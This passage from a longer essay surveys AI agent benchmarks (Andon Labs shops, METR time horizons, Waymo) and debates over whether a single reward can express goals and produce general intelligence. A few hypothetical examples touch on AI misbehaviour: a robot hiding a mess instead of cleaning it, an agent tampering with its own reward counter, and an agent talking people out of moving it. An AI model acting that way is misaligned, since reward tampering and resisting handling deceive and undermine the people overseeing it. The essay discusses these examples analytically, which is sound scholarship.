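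The newsroom vending machine failed differently, because its customers were trying to trick it. Luna has a harder job than either. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave Luna $100,000. After five months, $60,000 was left, and a reporter from SFGate found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. The shop stocked board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks. When the reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

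It is hard to tell how much of the loss is Luna's fault. Many new shops lose money, and no human manager ran an identical one for comparison. Luna's revenue was also far below the cost of running the model, which is a separate problem from choosing bad stock. Luna also doesn't run the shop alone. Felix Carson, a clerk there, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager". Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, and early business was good, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

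Models do better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Averaged over five runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The simulation tests whether a model can stay coherent over that year. But its designers decided in advance how customers and suppliers would behave, so it can't test how a model would handle a customer they hadn't imagined.

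### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled programmers and other experts to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. Agents then try the same tasks, six times each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a curve fitted to the results predicts each agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. Written out, the curve is

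p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 10 hours. If β is 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 2.5 hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

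The length of the tasks that AI models can finish, measured by the time a person would need, has grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

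The trend is more certain than any single estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

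Longer tasks also aren't always harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third.

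METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring, so agents don't have to interpret vague goals, deal with other people or work without feedback. For general intelligence, these omissions matter more than the statistics. METR compares the agents with a new employee or a contractor, not with someone who has known the project for years.

The November update added work that requires judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year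 earlier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' real two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the results varied greatly with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

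Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared this kind of data with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for 80% reliability in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The comparison is harsher than necessary, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a separate index of model ability instead of METR's own tests, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

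Still, OpenAI's two figures, a success rate of about 50% on three-hour tasks and 80% on 12-minute tasks, give a β of about 0.5. In real research, then, the length of a task is a weak guide to whether the agent will complete it. Much of the difficulty must come from something else, such as knowing what a colleague meant.

### Paid projects and unfamiliar homes

Freelance work has to be good enough for a client to accept. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects included animation, architecture, game design and data analysis, and half had taken more than 11 hours. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects.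 Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files and unfinished work.

That figure describes the agents of 2025, which were far weaker than GPT-6 Astra. It is still a useful comparison because the same generation of models could already complete software tasks of two hours or more about half the time. Part of the gap arose because most of these projects took much longer. But these projects also end in something a person has to look at, like a video or a floor plan, and an agent that can't judge how it looks will not detect that it has failed.

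Physical tasks in the real world can require a robot to work in places it was not trained in. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot controller called π0.5 in houses that had not appeared in its training data. The controller is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", outputs the next small step in words, and then produces the movements. The robots put dishes in sinks, wiped up spills and made beds, in jobs lasting up to 10 or 15 minutes. They did not always succeed, and sometimes needed several attempts.

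The company also varied how many homes contributed to the training data. Performance in new homes improved as that number rose, and with about 100 homes it roughly matched that of a controller trained in the test homes. Only about 400 hours of the data came from robots moving around homes. Over 97% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. So for familiar chores, a new house need not be a serious obstacle. The experiment didn't test new kinds of chore, or whether the robot would still do well in a home where the furniture had been moved around over a year.

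### Good at driving

Waymo's driverless cars have done far better than any shop-running agent, in a setting where mistakes can kill. Over more than 270 million miles without a driver, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, according to company figures cited in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). They provide over half a million rides a week.

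On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a section of freeway near San Francisco that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

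Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective changes, but the cars still entered construction zones afterwards. Cars can keep failing in one rare kind of situation and still have an excellent average over millions of miles, because rare situations barely affect the average. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the older miles may not describe the present system. He added that remote staff can help when a car runs into trouble.

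But even if Waymo solved construction zones completely, its cars would still be narrow. They cope with partial views, strangers, real-time decisions and the risk of serious harm, but they pursue only one kind of goal, getting a passenger to an address.

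## Can every goal be expressed as a reward?

A driverless car's designers can reward it for getting closer to the address and penalise it for danger. For an agent that is meant to pursue many goals, there has to be a suitable reward for every goal that someone might want to give it. Richard Sutton proposed that there always is one. His reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that we can usefully think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected value of the sum, over time, of a "received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number, and an expected value is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

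*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines the reward hypothesis with McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. If the hypothesis is wrong, some goals cannot be given to a reward maximiser, however capable it is. The hypothesis is only that a suitable reward exists for every goal. The claim that maximising a reward would produce intelligence is a separate one, called the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

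### A goal that a simple reward cannot express

In a Markov decision process, the reward normally depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call this a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen and the bathroom on alternate days, using either a red or a blue cloth each day. For hygiene, the owner wants a different cloth used in each room, but doesn't mind which goes where.

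Let K_red be the total discounted reward the robot would collect in the kitchen if it always used the red cloth there, and define K_blue, B_red and B_blue in the same way. The choice of cloth doesn't affect which room comes next, so the value of each policy is the sum of a kitchen term and a bathroom term.

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | K_red + B_blue |
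| Blue | Red | Yes | K_blue + B_red |
| Red | Red | No | K_red + B_red |
| Blue | Blue | No | K_blue + B_blue |

The values of the two good policies add up to K_red + K_blue + B_red + B_blue, and so do the values of the two bad ones. No choice of rewards can make each good policy worth more than each bad one, because the good total would then be higher.

Other goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward for a similar reason. For example, an agent on a grid might have to keep moving in one direction, which can be any of the four. A Markov reward that favours all four of these policies will also favour some mixture of them.

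The answer also depends on how strictly we read "express". Suppose the owner accepts any policy that uses the red cloth in at least one room. A reward of one point for each use of red puts all three acceptable policies above the fourth, which uses blue in both rooms. But no Markov reward can make the three exactly equal and still better than the fourth. For the three to be equal, red and blue would have to be worth the same in each room, and then the fourth policy would be equal to them too.

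These failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provided an efficient algorithm that finds a reward or reports that none exists.

A Markov reward can always favour one particular policy, for example by giving a point whenever the agent does what that policy would do. The owner could therefore insist on red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom. But this replaces the goal with one way of achieving it, and for a harder goal, such as winning at chess, the designer would already have to know the solution.

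They also found that some goals have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for general agents, because a designer may need to know where the agent will operate before writing the reward. That is difficult if the agent is supposed to handle environments nobody has specified in advance.

### Adding memory

The two cloths stop being a problem if the state includes which cloth the robot used last. The designer can then give one point whenever today's cloth differs from yesterday's. Both good policies earn a point every day after the first, and both bad ones earn nothing. This makes four states instead of two, one for each combination of room and previous cloth.

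The robot has few possibilities to keep track of here, but the number can grow very quickly. Suppose the owner wants it to cook all 30 dishes in a recipe book before repeating any. It has to remember which dishes it has cooked, and there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets. If the reward could depend on the whole history, there would be even more possibilities to track, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

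Designers can reduce this burden by recording only what the goal requires. A reward machine moves between a few internal states as relevant events happen and gives rewards according to its state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express some rankings of policies that Markov rewards can't.

The device that gives the reward can also store the memory on its own. The robot would then sometimes get a point and sometimes get nothing for what looks to it like the same action in the same room, which would make the goal harder to learn.

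### The five conditions

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, the preferences must also cover lotteries, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

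The first condition, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, either one is preferred or they are equally good. Suppose the house is on fire and the robot can save either the family photographs or a grandmother's letters. The owner may be unable to rank them, even with a £5 note tucked among the photographs. In that case the two aren't equally good, because the note would then make the photographs the better choice. No reward can represent this, since for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of happiness and justice, which may have no common measure.

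Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A group can break this condition even if each member is consistent. Suppose three housemates rank dinners from best to worst. The first ranks them curry, pizza, soup; the second pizza, soup, curry; and the third soup, curry, pizza. Two of the three prefer curry to pizza, two prefer pizza to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. A robot that followed the majority would need a higher reward for curry than for pizza, for pizza than for soup, and for soup than for curry, which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities to show a limit on what developers can achieve when they learn a reward from the pooled judgements of many people.

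Independence means that if we prefer one option to another, we still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Many people break this condition in the Allais paradox. In a simple version, they would rather have £3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of £4,000, but they would rather have a 20% chance of £4,000 than a 25% chance of £3,000. The second choice is the same as the first, except that there is now a 75% chance of getting nothing before either option applies. No way of assigning values to the sums of money fits both choices.

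Goals that limit an average can also break independence. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) discusses problems in which an agent maximises one reward while others restrict what it may do. Suppose the robot's owner wants as many clean surfaces as possible before a party, provided that the robot breaks no more than one plate on average. Careful cleaning produces 10 clean surfaces and breaks nothing. Fast cleaning produces 30 but breaks two plates, so careful cleaning is better.

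We can now mix each option half and half with careful cleaning. The first option is still careful cleaning, but the second becomes a coin toss between fast and careful cleaning. On average, the coin toss produces 20 clean surfaces and breaks one plate, so it is now the better option. A single reward can't reproduce this change in preference by penalizing broken plates. Fast cleaning is best if the penalty per plate is below 10 points, careful cleaning is best if it is above 10, and all the options tie if it is exactly 10.

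The fourth condition, continuity, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who won't accept any risk to a baby, however small, for a cleaner kitchen breaks this condition.

These four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet the conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of a number called utility. A designer can turn utility into a reward by giving the agent the change in utility after each step. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so calculating it may require a complete memory of the past.

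The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for this memory. It concerns what happens when we add the same first step, t, to two histories A and B. The strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on A or B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The owner's preferences about the cloths violate this condition. The owner wants blue in the bathroom if the robot used red in the kitchen, and red if it used blue. So at least one of these first steps must reverse a preference or create one where there was none, which multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot do.

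If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of step t alone, the condition becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation.

A goal can break more than one condition. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that dislikes variance, meaning unpredictability in its total reward. They attribute the problem to the fifth condition and suggest adding to the state, which can make the right behaviour optimal in their example. But penalising variance also breaks independence. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by their average minus three times their variance. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but it prefers a certain 0 to a coin toss between 0 and 1, which it rates at 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. Mixing both options with 0 reverses its preference, which violates independence however much memory the agent has.

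### Several rewards instead of one

Silver, Sutton and colleagues claimed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighting objectives rules out some reasonable compromises.

Suppose the robot has three plans for the evening. Vacuuming scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, doing nothing scores 0 and 10, and sweeping with a broom scores 4 for each. An owner who wants some of both may well choose the broom, but no weighted average of the two scores ranks it first. If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the broom's average is always 4, while the better of the other two plans averages at least 5.

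The natural reply is to change the formula. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the broom gets 4 and the other plans get 0. The reward is still a single number, although the robot or its designer has to track both scores until the evening ends. A single number can represent any trade-off in this way if the owner can rank all the outcomes consistently, gives each a finite value, and judges a gamble by the average of those values.

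That last requirement can fail. Suppose one housemate wants cleanliness and another wants quiet, and the robot tosses a coin between vacuuming and doing nothing. The lower score is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the average reward is 0. But each housemate's expected score is 5, which is more than either would get with the broom. An owner who compares the housemates' expected scores will prefer the coin toss, even though each plan alone leaves one housemate with nothing. This preference violates independence, so no formula based on the evening's outcome can express it.

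Vamplew and colleagues also point out that combining rewards into a single total loses information. A robot that receives 7 points can't tell whether it earned 5 for cleanliness and 2 for quiet or the other way round. If quiet becomes more important because the baby has fallen asleep, the robot has to learn from the new rewards. A robot that sees both scores can use the same experience to learn good policies for many different weights, and switch between them immediately. This is a good reason to give general agents several rewards, but it doesn't show that a single reward couldn't express the goal.

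*The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022) proves that no Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot's task might require that it can always get back to its charger. In a familiar house, a designer could find the places where the robot would get stuck and penalise it for entering them. This is impossible if the same reward has to work in houses that nobody has inspected.

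### Putting safety first

Some priorities cannot be expressed as a single number by any formula. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a clean kitchen and 2 for a spotless one, and loses a million if the baby is harmed. It will make the kitchen spotless whenever doing so adds less than about a one-in-a-million risk of harm to the baby. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study goals of this kind. They build on Hausner's 1954 result, which covers preferences that meet the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but not necessarily continuity. A list of numbers in order of priority can represent such preferences. The lists are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. For the robot, the first number would measure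 the baby's safety and the second would be the ordinary reward.

With discounting, each of these goals has a policy that involves no randomness and is best from every starting state. For goals that limit an average, like the one about broken plates, the best policy may need randomness and may depend on the starting state.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals make sense only when no gain can make up for a loss in the first priority, and that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, suppose any two policies in a particular house either carry equal risk or differ in risk by at least 0.001, and their ordinary rewards differ by at most 10. Any penalty above 10,000 will put safety first. In a house with smaller differences in risk, the same penalty could fail to do so.

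Few people probably have goals like this. Almost everything the robot does will change the baby's risk slightly, so its options will very rarely tie on safety and the kitchen will hardly ever matter. Most parents will carry a baby downstairs to answer the door, even though staying put would be slightly safer.

### Hunger, thirst and survival

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single objective can account for an animal's behaviour. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an individual animal seeks food, water and sex, and tries to avoid pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. The value of food compared with water also changes as the animal becomes hungrier or thirstier.

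However, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) concede in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that having several drives is not enough to refute the reward hypothesis. If the state includes how hungry the animal is, a single reward function can give more reward for food when the animal is hungrier.

Their own argument is that many drives work as limits. An animal tries to keep its body temperature within a range it can survive, not to maximise it. Another of their examples is gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". This has the same structure as cleaning without breaking too many plates, so it can violate independence, and the best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with even odds.

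The argument works only if the limit applies to an average. If an animal dies whenever its temperature passes a certain point, the reward can stop at death, which gives an agent that maximises expected total reward a reason to stay well below that point. Hamidi and Deacon show that a limit on average risk would be a problem for the reward hypothesis, but they don't show that real animals have such limits as goals.

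They also argue that completeness fails, because evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank. Grass is indeed neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. But completeness applies to the preferences behind one agent's goal, and no organism has to choose which kind of organism to be.

The experimental evidence they cite is mainly about learning. Different dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting different features of a reward, and artificial agents with several competing "selves" have beaten agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. This supports giving an agent several signals to learn from, but it doesn't show that a single number couldn't express the agent's goal.

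### Must a rational goal meet the conditions?

The proofs show which preferences a Markov reward can represent. Researchers still disagree about whether a goal can be reasonable if it breaks one of the proofs' conditions.

The fifth condition isn't a requirement of rationality, since it isn't irrational to want different cloths in different rooms. Transitivity has the best claim to be one. An agent with the housemates' cycle of preferences would pay a penny to swap soup for pizza, another to swap pizza for curry, and a third to swap curry for soup. It would end up with the soup it started with and three pennies less. Completeness is much harder to defend. The robot has to save either the photographs or the letters, but the owner may still have no ranking of the two.

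Whether a preference violates independence depends heavily on how we describe the outcomes. If "both housemates had a fair chance" counts as part of the outcome, the coin toss leads to a better outcome than either plan alone, and the owner's preference no longer violates independence. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restricts independence to chance in the environment, excluding the agent's own random choices. A preference for acting unpredictably then follows from the axioms instead of violating them.

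We can defend the hypothesis against many counterexamples by redescribing outcomes, but this makes the hypothesis less informative. If anything can count as part of an outcome, almost any behaviour will fit some reward, so we learn very little about a behaviour by calling it reward maximisation.

The theorem also relies on a particular way of ranking policies. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are always preferred to the other's. Abel and Ho point out that this is only one possible choice. If two robots take turns being ahead forever, for example, neither ranks above the other under this rule.

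Under this interpretation, an owner whose preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions can always express a goal as a reward, given enough memory. An owner who can't rank two values, or who won't accept any risk to a baby whatever the benefit, has to change the goal or express it as something other than a reward.

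## Would maximising a single reward be enough for general intelligence?

A reward can express a goal without requiring much intelligence from the agent. For example, a thermostat rewarded for keeping a room at 20 degrees could collect almost the maximum reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that this changes when the world is complex enough. Its hypothesis is that intelligence, and all the abilities that go with it, can be understood as ways of getting as much reward as possible. The argument has four steps.

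1. Rich environments, such as the natural world, are so complex that an agent needs many abilities to earn much reward in them.
2. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
3. So one reward in one rich environment can be enough to produce all the abilities that make up general intelligence.
4. An agent that is good enough at learning from trial and error would acquire them.

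One of their examples is a kitchen robot whose only reward is a measure of cleanliness. To maximise it, the robot must tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they are. It also needs language, to predict future mess from what people are saying, and enough social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. A designer could encourage any of these abilities by rewarding it directly, for instance with a point for every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the abilities will arise from the cleanliness reward alone.

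"Reward is enough" warns in a footnote against confusing its hypothesis with Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single reward can express any goal. Its own hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal, and either could be true without the other. No single reward can express the goal of an owner who can't rank the family photographs against the grandmother's letters, but a robot that maximised cleanliness might still become intelligent. Vamplew and colleagues' case for using several rewards therefore doesn't refute most of the argument in "Reward is enough".

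Silver and colleagues define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. But Legg and Hutter add up an agent's scores over many environments, while Silver and colleagues think that maximising one reward in a single rich environment is enough for general intelligence. For example, an animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, get injured and live through a drought. To keep eating, it has to forage, fight and flee, and apply what it learned in one situation to the next.

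### Pebbles in a box and pebbles in the world

The reward can apparently be very simple. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually build a corporation.

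Now suppose the same agent is in a bare box with 100 pebbles and a tray. It needs to see a pebble, grip it and drop it in the tray, and after 100 pebbles there is nothing left to do. The reward is the same in both cases, so the difference in the abilities it needs must come from the tides, people and quarries. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's abilities will depend on its environment, so "Reward is enough" means that reward is enough in a rich environment.

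Some rewards take little intelligence to earn, even in a complex environment. Suppose a robot in a busy house earns a point for each minute nobody moves it. If someone moves it for one minute a week, it earns 10,079 of a possible 10,080 points by doing nothing. Learning to talk people out of moving it would earn it only one more point a week. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would gain far more from intelligence, because a quarry produces thousands of times as many pebbles as a walk on the beach. Silver and colleagues claim only that many different rewards would be enough for general intelligence, so a few exceptions don't refute them. But whether a reward is enough depends on how much extra reward each ability brings, as well as on how complex the environment is.

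The agent also has to care about the distant future. Suppose it can pick up 12 pebbles a minute, or build a quarry that will produce 60,000 a minute. With a discount factor of 0.95 per minute, picking up pebbles forever is worth 12/(1 − 0.95) = 240. A quarry that took a day to build would be worth less than a trillionth of a pebble, because a day has 1,440 minutes and 0.95^1,440 is almost zero. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would never plan that far ahead. This fits the finding of Richens and colleagues that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without having a world model.

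A rich environment may also contain shortcuts to reward. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) describes a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. Similarly, a pebble collector that could access its own counter might add a billion points directly. Gaining access could take considerable skill, but afterwards the agent would no longer need to know about tides or quarries.

### Subgoals and new goals

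An agent that ran a corporation to collect pebbles would be very good at achieving a wide range of subgoals, but it wouldn't necessarily take on a new terminal goal. If someone asked it to bake a cake, it would do so only if that led to more pebbles. It could still be generally intelligent, because general intelligence depends on what an agent can achieve rather than on its terminal goal. We could test whether it can bake by offering it 1,000 pebbles for a cake.

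But an agent trained to collect pebbles might also fail at baking. Silver and colleagues say that learning will produce the abilities that an environment "repeatedly" demands, and collecting pebbles may never have required baking. An agent that already understood heat, recipes and shops might manage anyway, but whether it understands them depends on how much it had to learn to pursue its single goal. The calculation by Harwood and colleagues suggests that this can be very little.

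Richens and colleagues provide some support for the view that a single reward could be enough. Their proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of simple either-or goals, such as reaching one place or another. They suggest that learning a few such tasks could give an agent enough knowledge of its world to generalise, in principle, to any task. They also suggest that this could explain how animals came to reason and imagine without any special pressure from social life or scarce food. If a single reward regularly made an agent choose between long, uncertain plans, the agent might have to learn almost as much as one with many goals. But the theorem doesn't establish this, because it is about agents that receive their goals as inputs, not agents that invent their own subgoals.

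Sutton thinks people already maximise a single reward. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson that someone who wants a fancy car and a nice home seems to have two goals, but is really choosing between strategies for getting one reward. Doina Precup, another of the paper's four authors, has been less committed to the slogan. Her 2025 lecture slides at McGill University, *Reward is Enough*, are subtitled "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough", though they still present the single-reward hypothesis. The plural "goals" is closer to the evidence from Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents that can reach many goals.

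### AlphaZero

The main evidence in the paper comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its reward was zero until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these together, and discovered new openings, because doing so helped it win.

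A program could show an ability in its play without having anything like the matching concept inside. Abel and colleagues therefore ask whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as behaviour. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They recorded its internal activity on many positions, then used a simple linear formula to try to predict from that activity how each position scored on concepts such as king safety. For many concepts, this worked better than predicting the score from the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed the relevant information.

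The concepts also appeared in a sensible order. Early in training, the network's judgement of a position depended mainly on material, meaning how many pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later, and a second training run developed in much the same way. McGrath and colleagues point out that their method shows only correlation, so it can't prove that the network uses these concepts to choose moves.

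Still, AlphaZero's network must contribute a lot to its play. It beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Some of what it learned may be new to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human ones, and four top grandmasters studied the concepts behind them for the paper.

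Within chess, one simple reward produced many abilities that nobody rewarded separately, but it did not produce general intelligence. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that learned chess couldn't play Go. The learning method was general but no single trained agent was, although *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that AlphaZero's designers had also done much of the thinking. They gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict the results of moves instead of using supplied rules in its search. But its designers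 still chose what it observed and which actions it could take.

Self-play also helped by giving the program an opponent of equal skill. When two beginners move at random, one of them sometimes wins, so the program can start learning immediately. As it improves, so does its opponent. A beginner that played only Stockfish would lose every game and learn very little. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles in the human world usually wouldn't have rivals exactly as good as itself.

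### What a learner would find

The best behaviour in an environment may include abilities that no learner would discover. Suppose a safe full of pebbles opens with a 20-digit code. The best behaviour is to type the code, which is easy. But every wrong code earns the same reward of zero, so an agent that doesn't know the code can only guess, and at a billion codes per second it would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

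Silver and colleagues acknowledge that learning can fail in artificial environments like this, and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will become intelligent in practice. Roitblat was unimpressed, telling TechTalks (*DeepMind scientists*, 2021) that trial and error might be enough with unlimited time, but so would an infinite number of monkeys at typewriters.

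The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning, because a monkey doesn't type any better after getting a word right. An agent can also learn from much more than the reward. In chess, its value function rises and falls throughout the game, so it can learn from a bad move without waiting to lose. It can learn to predict its observations, and it can learn by watching others. In the human world, an agent that wanted the pebbles in the safe could look for someone who knew the code.

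Some abilities increase reward only once an agent has learned many parts of them. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles collects none in a week spent studying company law, and the studying probably won't help it collect more the next week either. If it keeps only the changes that soon bring more reward, it will become excellent at collecting pebbles but won't develop such abilities. Silver and colleagues write that if an agent can continually improve its reward, it must eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly requires. That is plausible, but most of the difficulty is in building an agent that can keep improving.

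In slides on the paper, Precup calls it a thought experiment and says the challenge for researchers is to maximise reward efficiently, but that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (Rajagopal, 2023) lists other open questions, including which learning algorithm to use and how an agent can quickly apply what it has learned to new tasks.

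Silver is now trying to answer such questions commercially. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

### Can one reward train every part of a mind?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to the paper in 2021 with *Reward Is Not Enough*. He asks the reader to design a young bird that has to learn to sing, and argues that its brain needs more than one reward signal. One part of the brain controls the notes, and should get more reward when the song sounds better. Another part decides whether to practise or look for food. Practice matters most when the bird sings badly, so this part should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

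Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would find practice unrewarding and give up just when it needs to continue. According to Byrnes, birds avoid this problem because the two parts evolved to receive different signals.
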